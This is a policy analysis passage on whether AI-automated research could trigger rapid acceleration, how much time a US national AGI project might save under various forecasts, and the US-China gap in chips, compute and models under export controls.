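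Suppose that a company's research labour grows a thousandfold while its compute stays the same, and that the two started out equally important. With an elasticity of 2.58, its effective research effort rises about 330-fold. With an elasticity of 1 it rises 32-fold, with 0.5 it only doubles, and with zero it doesn't rise (own arithmetic, using the standard formula).

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that r > 1 is enough for an explosion only if the elasticity is above 1. Below that, an explosion happens only if new ideas get easier to find as methods improve. But then a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

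One study tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers' labour and computing power from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It examined whether the companies used much more compute per employee as compute got cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The elasticity was 2.58 when compute was counted as a raw amount, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. It was about zero when compute was counted as the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models, which means one could hardly replace the other. The results differ because training runs grew so fast that each full-sized experiment became more expensive, even though each operation got cheaper.

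Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, and because the companies rarely publish their research compute, Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of full-sized experiments, one of the two inputs in their second model, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times its training compute. Any constant ratio would give the same results, but one that changed over the years would not.

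Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could get around the shortage. Better methods reduce the computation needed for training, so the same chips can run more experiments, and training runs that now take months could get shorter. Whitfill and Wu's second model suggests a limit to this. Better methods also make the largest AI model more capable, so a company that wants to test ideas at full size can still run only as many tests as before. AI researchers would escape this limit if they learned to predict from small experiments what will work in large ones. Human researchers often can't do this, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5.

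Some research tasks may also continue to need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both letting AI do more research per unit of compute and shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, making AI more efficient helps less and less as long as some of them still require people. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments.

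### What the companies report

Almost all the evidence about how much research AI already does comes from the companies that sell AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of its own work, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, where the AI "leads", it does most of the task while a person gives a general instruction and supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or worked with more autonomy. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

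Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements.

The index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast (own arithmetic, treating the shares as shares of working time). Much of the speed-up would therefore come late, as AI takes over the last tasks that hold up the rest.

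Anthropic staff surveyed about the model Claude Mythos Preview reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the figure at 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic risk report from February, doubts that such surveys give well-calibrated answers. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

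OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI clearly finds the agents worth paying for, but the chart doesn't measure what they discovered.

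The technology writer Ramez Naam is unconvinced. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

METR has also run a test outside the companies, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made the training 33 times as fast over 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. METR estimated that each additional percent of improvement took human contributors about $2,500 worth of work, so $10,000 of human work would have produced about 4 percent (own arithmetic). The AI models made only small contributions. The test was hard because the easy improvements had already been made, but automated researchers would face the same difficulty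 as their field advances.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures from AI companies, and may be unable to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. A government planning a project around automated AI research would have the same problem unless it required the companies to report.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

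Cunningham and colleagues combined the available numbers in September 2026. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- how much methods improve for a given increase in research effort, which is r, and which they set at 1;
- how much research effort rises when AI gets one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks;
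- how many points AI gains from better methods, which they put at about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

With these values, each additional point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's best model had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive in that time, each point would have added about 9 percent, so the loop was not yet strong enough. To reach 15 percent per point, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points (own arithmetic).

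That result depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues assumed a threefold improvement a year. At sixfold, another published estimate, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, which equals their estimate of the actual gain. At tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess, it falls to 7 percent and the loop would already sustain itself (own arithmetic, leaving their other values unchanged). But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity figure is very likely too high. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop remains below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more as models improve.

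A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training involves two steps that cost the same, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, training still costs half as much as before, and progress slows until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speedup a growth spurt.

They also think AI might improve faster at easily checked work, such as programming, without improving faster at other work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) also disputes that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI automates AI research. If so, a project could have a long lead in software but a short one in much of the work that matters economically.

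Two members of the team nevertheless wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that none of the evidence for such bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records, was 8 percent.

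### What an acceleration would do to a lead

A milder acceleration would still matter in a race. Suppose two developers have equal resources, but one is six months behind. While effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the leader has √12, or about 3.5, times as much as the rival. The leader then automates its research, and its growth rises to 100-fold a year. Six months later, the leader's effective compute has grown by a factor of √100 = 10, and the rival has just reached the level at which the leader sped up, so the gap is tenfold. If the rival then speeds up in the same way, the gap stays tenfold and the rival remains six months behind.

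| Lead in time | Gap at 12× a year | Gap at 100× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 3.5-fold | 10-fold |
| 12 months | 12-fold | 100-fold |

A tenfold gap in effective compute would produce a smaller gap in ability. If better methods help as much as extra training compute did in the data on time horizons, the leader's AI could complete tasks 1.7 times as long as the rival's at the slower pace, and 2.8 times as long at the faster one. (All figures in this example are this report's own arithmetic.)

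The lead in time grows only if the rival can't speed up in the same way, for example because it has too few chips to automate research on the same scale. If the rival's growth stayed at 12-fold a year, it would be 29-fold behind one year after the leader sped up, and would need 16 months to reach the level the leader had by then.

Pooling chips would help most once AI does all the research. While people supply two thirds of the research input, 3.5 times the chips raises the total by only about half. Once AI replaces those people, chips run both the researchers and their experiments, so the same increase raises the total 3.5-fold, whether or not labour can replace compute. If the AI researchers duplicate so much work that their pace rises only with the square root of their input, research speeds up about 1.9-fold. The project would therefore make a year's worth of one company's discoveries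 in about three and a half to six and a half months, at least until ideas got harder to find.

A project would lose this advantage if it used the extra chips to train a model that was 3.5 times larger, because each full-sized experiment would then need 3.5 times as much compute. Pooling doesn't change r, so it can't make a loop self-sustaining if it wouldn't be otherwise. A disruption would also lose more progress when progress was faster. If a merger stopped research for six months while effective compute would have grown 100-fold a year, the project would give up a tenfold gain. To avoid such a loss, it would have to finish most of its reorganisation before the loop became strong, when nobody could be sure that it would.

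The opposing view is that rivals would have time to respond because the loop strengthens gradually. Anthropic's figures fit this so far, since Claude passed through many intermediate stages before it led a quarter of the work. OpenAI announced its research intern in the same month, so neither company is the only one with such a loop. The gap would also shrink again if the acceleration were temporary. Growth would return to 12-fold a year for the leader, then for the rival six months later, and the gap would fall from tenfold back to 3.5-fold.

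Copying could matter more than the acceleration. If a rival learned enough from the leader's published work, products or stolen files to cut its lag from six months to three, and had the chips to use what it learned, it would be behind by a factor of 3.2 at the faster pace, slightly less than before the acceleration began.

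## How many years could be saved

If the United States started a national project at the beginning of 2027 and AGI would otherwise arrive in 2029, the project would probably save a few months at best. If AGI would otherwise take until the mid-2030s, it might save a year or more. These estimates come from two simple models, one in which the project jumps ahead once and one in which it works at a faster pace. In both, the time saved depends heavily on when AGI would arrive without the project.

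### A single jump

In the pull-forward model, the project produces a one-time gain, after which progress returns to its old rate. Pooling the frontier developers' chips would save about 6 to 13 months if methods improve threefold a year, and a 16-fold jump in compute would save 13 to 24 months. The overall range is about half a year to two years. The lower half is more plausible because all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 would not have been enough for a 16-fold jump.

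A jump of a given size saves less time when ordinary progress is faster, and ordinary progress may recently have sped up a lot. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If the whole industry is improving at that pace, the range shrinks to 3 to 12 months (own arithmetic).

METR's finding is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

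### A faster pace

In the speed-up model, the project takes s years to set up and then works k times as fast as the companies would have. T is the number of years until AGI without a project. If progress continues normally during set-up, T − s years of ordinary progress remain when the project gets going, and it finishes them in (T − s)/k years. Subtracting gives:

time saved = (T − s)(1 − 1/k)

Suppose that the project takes one year to set up and then works 1.5 times as fast, which cuts the remaining time to AGI by a third. If AGI was two years away, one year remains after set-up, and the project saves 4 months. If AGI was ten years away, nine years remain, and the project saves 3 years. If AGI arrives before the project is ready, the project saves nothing.

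No direct evidence supports a k of 1.5. Levin and Maas loosely define a sprint to AGI as one that shortens a path of a decade or more to between 3.5 and 8 years. If set-up takes a year, cutting ten years to 3.5 requires a k of 3.6, and cutting it to 8 requires a k of 1.3 (own arithmetic). But they had in mind a far larger increase in resources than any government could now arrange.

The estimates for pooling suggest a lower k. While people do most of the research, having 3.5 times as many chips would make methods improve about 1.5 times as fast. Since methods account for less than half of progress, k would be about 1.2. The savings would then fall to 2 months if T is two years and 18 months if T is ten. To raise k to 1.5 through better methods alone, the project would have to improve them about tenfold a year instead of threefold (own arithmetic), which is more plausible once AI does most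 of the research.

### When a project would cost time

Progress probably wouldn't continue normally while officials negotiated with five companies and vetted their staff. Let d be the fraction of the ordinary pace that researchers keep up during set-up. The formula becomes:

time saved = T(1 − 1/k) − s(1 − d/k)

If research runs at half pace for the year, it loses six months of progress, which a project running at 1.5 times the normal pace (k = 1.5) needs four months to make up. That project breaks even if AGI was two years away at the start of the year, and delays AGI by two months if it was 18 months away. If research stops completely for the year, the same project breaks even only if AGI was three years away, and delays AGI by four months if it was two years away (own arithmetic).

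### Why the faster pace could not last

To save three years when AGI is ten years away, the project would have to progress 1.5 times as fast for six years. Suppose the leading company's compute grows fourfold a year. To grow 1.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, the project's compute would have to grow eightfold a year, doubling every year relative to what the company would have had. Pooling gives the project a 3.5-fold advantage, which is enough to sustain that pace for less than two years. Even taking every AI chip in the world would sustain it for only a little over three years (own arithmetic).

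After that, the project would need chip factories to expand faster than they now do for the whole industry, and someone would have to pay for the chips. If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubles every year, it passes $30 trillion, roughly today's US GDP, in 2032. The companies' own growth would have to slow well before then. The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, also forecasts that growth in compute and research staff will slow over time.

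If a project speeds up progress to k times its ordinary pace for h years, it saves h × (k − 1) years. Three years at 1.5 times the ordinary pace saves 18 months, however distant AGI was, which is within the range of the pull-forward model. This figure is approximate, because a given lead in compute saves more months when compute would otherwise grow slowly. Even so, it would be a mistake to apply the 1.5-fold speed-up to several decades of progress when it lasts only three years.

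### When forecasters expect AGI

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones on the way to AGI. Its automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published their latest individual medians for it in August:

- Daniel Kokotajlo: November 2027, with an 80 percent range from January 2027 to April 2030
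- Brendan Halstead: January 2029, with a range from January 2027 to January 2050
- Eli Lifland: January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070

All three assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

One of their methods extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already doubled programmers' speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive when programmers were 20 times as fast as without AI. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes a little over four doublings, or until May 2028. But a METR study found that programmers were only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, although METR thought this was too low. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030 (own arithmetic).

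The group shortened its forecasts sharply after METR's November report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That is close to this report's definition of AGI. The August dates for the automated coder are therefore probably out of date, since an AI that can replace researchers should also be able to replace programmers.

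Other people who follow AI closely are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the well-known forecasts rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied.

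METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. METR notes that changing a single parameter in the larger model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper predates METR's work at Anthropic.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had thought it could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He thinks researchers must first solve several problems, including how a model can keep learning from experience. He also admits that he uses urgent language partly to make governments pay attention.

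In late October 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus put the first general AI system at 8 November 2030. To qualify, a system must meet several criteria, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a Manifold prediction market that copies the Metaculus question. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives the Metaculus date on 4 September as February 2033, so the forecast came forward by more than two years in under two months.

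### The savings under each forecast

The savings in the table are this report's own arithmetic, based on the assumption that the project starts in January 2027, takes a year to set up and then works 1.5 times as fast. Each saving applies to the milestone named in its row, and a minus sign means that the project delays that milestone. The last row is an example of a much later date, not a forecast.

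| Forecast and milestone | Expected date | Time left | Saved by a single jump | Saved by a faster pace | Faster pace, after a set-up year at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder (Aug 2026) | Nov 2027 | 10 months | None | None | −5 months |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI that does all white-collar work (Nov 2026) | Around the end of 2027 | 1 year | None | None | −4 months |
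| Halstead, automated coder (Aug 2026) | Jan 2029 | 2 years | 6–12 months | 4 months | 0 |
| Hassabis, AGI (Oct 2026) | 2028 or 2029 | About 2 years | 6–12 months | 4 months | 0 |
| Lifland, automated coder (Aug 2026) | Jan 2030 | 3 years | 6–24 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Metaculus, first general AI system (Oct 2026) | Nov 2030 | 3 years 10 months | 6–24 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| METR, AI does 99% of AI research and development (Feb 2026) | About 2032 | 5.5 years | 6–24 months | 18 months | 14 months |
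| Example of a much later date, AGI | 2050 | 23.5 years | 6–24 months | 7.5 years, or 18 months if the faster pace lasts three years | 7 years, or 12 months if it lasts three years |

The single-jump column assumes that progress continues at its historical rate and that the jump comes at the end of the set-up year, so the jump can't save more than the time left after that year. If progress ran at half its historical rate during the set-up year, the delay would cancel the first six months of any jump.

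The median forecasts are very uncertain. Metaculus gives a range from March 2028 to October 2036 for the first general AI system. At the early end, the project saves a month, or loses three months if work runs at half pace during the set-up year. At the late end, it saves almost three years, or 18 months if the faster pace lasts only three years. The forecasts also change over time, by more than most of these savings. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. By August it was November 2027.

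A January 2027 start is itself optimistic, since Metaculus forecasters expect a Manhattan- or Apollo-style AGI project to begin in February 2028. A project that started then and took a year to set up would have 21 months left before their date for the first general AI system, and would bring AGI forward by about 7 months (our calculation). The forecasters give only an 11 percent chance that a group within a government project will develop the first AGI.

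### Short forecasts and the case for a project

A national project makes most sense for people who expect AGI in roughly four to eight years and think the remaining work is mostly engineering. People who expect AGI very soon have the strongest reason to want a project, since they think the technology could soon decide which country is more powerful. But they should also expect a project to help least, because the government would spend most of the remaining time setting it up. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has time for a project but little reason to hurry. If AGI is that far off, researchers are probably missing some basic ideas, and a large training programme wouldn't necessarily find them.

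Expecting AGI soon doesn't always lead people to support a race. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies don't know how to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. They also expect China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself.

Supporters can reply that even a few months would matter if progress is very fast as AGI gets close. Mowshowitz expects that once AI can do all AI research, AI that can do all digital work will follow quickly, because companies would use the AI researchers to build it. If effective compute grows 100-fold a year at that stage, four months would bring a 4.6-fold gain, compared with 2.3-fold at the 12-fold yearly growth assumed for today (own arithmetic).

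That reply depends on how fast the last stage will be. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, an easier milestone, with a range from 8 months to almost ten years. In August, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the chance that the last stage will be very fast, because developers have to retrain a model before it can benefit from better methods.

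Four months of disruption near the end would also cancel that gain, so the reply is a better argument for preparing a project than for merging the companies now. Officials could write the contracts, get security clearances for key staff and plan the network links in advance, while the companies kept working. If that cut the set-up time from a year to three months, a project that started with AGI two years away would save seven months instead of four (this report's calculation).

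## How far apart the two countries are, and what pooling would change

American companies have roughly four to seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, but their best models are only about six months ahead. If only the United States pooled its frontier developers' chips, its largest project would have about ten times the compute of the largest Chinese one, compared with about three times without pooling. If China pooled too, the ratio would fall to about four, which is close to the ratio between the two countries' total compute.

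Estimates of the gap vary widely because they measure different things. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy, the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud computing, and the two sides level in models. The table gives the main measures, with ratios calculated for this report from published estimates.

| Measure | United States compared with China |
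|---|---|
| Output of AI chips, 2026 | 25 to 110 times |
| Computing power available to companies | 4 to 7 times |
| AI investment, 2026 | 5 to 7.5 times |
| Data-centre power capacity, end of 2026 | About 2.3 times |
| Best models | About 6 months ahead |

### Chip production

The widest gap is in making chips. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, Feith puts American output in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300 equivalents (the B300 is a recent Nvidia chip), against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a comparison of company roadmaps that is more favorable to Huawei, putting its total computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

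Huawei struggles with both the quality and the quantity of its chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says Huawei is probably stuck with 7-nanometre manufacturing, so it can't improve its chips by packing in more transistors, as Nvidia does. Its Ascend 910C is two older 910B processors in one package. Memory is a problem too. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has started producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of the output is usable.

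Price comparisons depend on what the buyer needs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the 910B was a third as fast as an H100 and cost a third as much, making it equally good value for raw arithmetic, but this comparison leaves out how quickly each chip gets data from its memory. A more recent Goldman Sachs report, summarised in 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, is less favourable to Chinese chips, estimating that they require two to four times as much capital spending for the same computing power and deliver only 10 to 30 percent as much computing power per watt.

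The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected the gap in AI capability to widen as export controls took effect, partly because a lead in compute tends to reinforce itself (CNAS, 2025).

### Installed computing power

Chinese companies have far more computing power than Chinese chipmakers could have supplied, because they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI server market in 2025 and Chinese chipmakers had 41 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

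In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China has about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, by adding up every identifiable source of chips. The next day, ChinaTalk published a separate estimate based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, which also came to about 2.8 million. The two writers hadn't compared numbers beforehand, but they say they are confident only to within a factor of ten, mainly because nobody knows how many chips China rents or smuggles.

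The five largest American owners had about 11 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, about four times China's total. The comparison is rough because some of the American owners' machines serve Chinese customers. Some other counts make China look weaker. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for instance, leaves out smuggled chips and credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

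Both countries have added many chips since then. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November that China was renting about 1.2 million H100 equivalents in large clusters abroad, and that rented chips made up about a fifth of its supply. If nearly all the rented chips are in large clusters, China's total is about 6 million. If Epoch AI's growth estimates hold, the American owners should have 28 to 43 million by the end of 2026, five to seven times China's total (own arithmetic).

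### Models

The gap in models is much smaller. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind in May 2025, and most estimates in 2026 are near the top of that range or slightly above it. The UK AI Security Institute put two open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates an overall American lead of 6.5 months.

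The best Chinese models are nearly level with the best American ones in popularity rankings but further behind on harder tests. On Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. If these scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time (own arithmetic). However, a joint US and British government assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, performed significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

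A large gap in compute also amounts to a fairly short lead when compute grows quickly. The Institute for Progress used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. That is also about how long effective compute takes to grow 16-fold if it grows 12-fold a year. The institute thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models.

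### Electricity and money

China's advantage in energy has not yet given it more data-centre capacity than the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. They tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities one by one, because published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15.

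China has another 20 gigawatts under construction or in planning. But Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were slow to move into new buildings, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. More electricity would therefore do little for China's AI companies now. It would help more if Huawei could make many more chips, since cheap, plentiful power would make the chips' poor energy efficiency less of a problem.

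Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI investment at 15 to 20 percent of the American level, with Chinese capital spending of $139 billion in 2026 and $193 billion in 2027. Goldman Sachs compares a narrower group of companies and gets $102 billion for China and $764 billion for the United States. Chinese companies also get less computing power for their money. If a Chinese company has a fifth of an American rival's budget and pays twice as much for each unit of computing power, it can buy a tenth as much as the rival (own arithmetic).

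Chinese spending is also concentrated. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that TikTok's owner might spend up to $70 billion in a single year, mostly from its own profits.

### The export controls at the end of 2026

The United States has barred sales of most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, made an exception. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. This made it possible to license sales of the H200, a previous-generation Nvidia chip. The rule caps shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold in the United States and requires that the exports not take manufacturing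 capacity from American customers.

American officials later approved nearly 900,000 AI chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. They may not all be delivered, because China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 so that its companies will buy domestic chips.

Chinese companies could still legally rent better chips abroad, but BIS restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, and 12 million units is about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit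 also covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips already installed if a data centre later takes on Chinese customers.

The rule also has two other main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which smugglers and Chinese customers have used. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes a limited exclusion for US-headquartered buyers, with monthly reporting.
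- Chinese companies that design chips need a licence to have most advanced designs made at foreign factories such as TSMC's. This closes a route by which they could certify for themselves that a chip was not a restricted AI chip.

Lin writes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some foreign data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, but the effects may come sooner. Lin cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had fallen behind schedule with its next model, and that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, which makes Kimi, said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

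Chinese companies could get around the rule in several ways. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, McGuire points out that it doesn't apply inside the United States, so a Chinese company that loses its machines in Malaysia could rent some in Virginia. The rule also exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems. The two largest Malaysian sites used by Chinese tenants have the same operator, which gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommendation systems, so officials would have to check that machines exempted for that use were not also training language models.

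Smuggled chips are even harder to track. The Institute for Progress estimates that they provide about a fifth of China's compute, and that rented machines provide nearly another quarter. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

ChinaTalk calculated that every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. To reach the six-month delay in the article's title, officials would have to stop more than half of the rented compute (own arithmetic). It helps that about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three places in the Malaysian state of Johor.

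### How much policy could move the gap

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares two directions for American policy, using the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all the computing power available to Chinese firms.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American AI chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the government enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. For each scenario, Rhodium considers both a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation, which assumes that effective compute grows 12-fold a year and that both countries have equally good methods.

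| American policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | 2030 gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7× | 5× | 8 months |
| Transactional | Strong | 7× | 3× | 5 months |
| Strict | Weak | 12× | 17× | 14 months |
| Strict | Strong | 12× | 5× | 8 months |

Strict enforcement would matter most at first, raising the 2027 gap from 6× to 12×. By 2030 the gap would depend at least as much on Chinese factories as on enforcement. Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two scenarios most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House will keep the government from committing to either.

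There are already signs of this. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on renting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November during a scandal over diverted chips, and ChinaTalk reports that Trump pressed the company's board to reinstate him.

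The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. Allowing sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's best chip, would lower that ratio to less than four. These ratios count only the chips added during the year, so they change much more than ratios of all installed chips would.

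### Anthropic's case and Nvidia's case

Anthropic wants tighter controls. It argues that Chinese developers have enough talent, data and electricity, and that a shortage of chips is their main constraint. It says the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they close the loopholes and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Like CNAS, it expects such a lead to reinforce itself. Anthropic also wants limits on how fast the most advanced models develop, but argues that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

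Rhodium's figures make the low end of that range plausible. A 12-fold gap in compute gives a 12-month lead if Chinese developers have equally good methods. On the same assumption, a 24-month lead would require a 144-fold gap, far larger than in any of the four cases. But if each country's methods improved only as fast as its own compute allowed, and neither country learned from the other, a 17-fold gap would give a lead of about 24 months (own arithmetic, assuming compute grows fourfold a year). The top of Anthropic's range therefore requires weak Chinese chip production and almost no flow of ideas between the countries, even though researchers publish papers and anyone can study open models.

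Huang argues that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner, and that selling it American compute would keep it dependent. Dependence could give the United States leverage later. Restrictions also send customers to Chinese chipmakers, and those orders let them produce at larger scale and fix problems. DeepSeek, for example, has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips.

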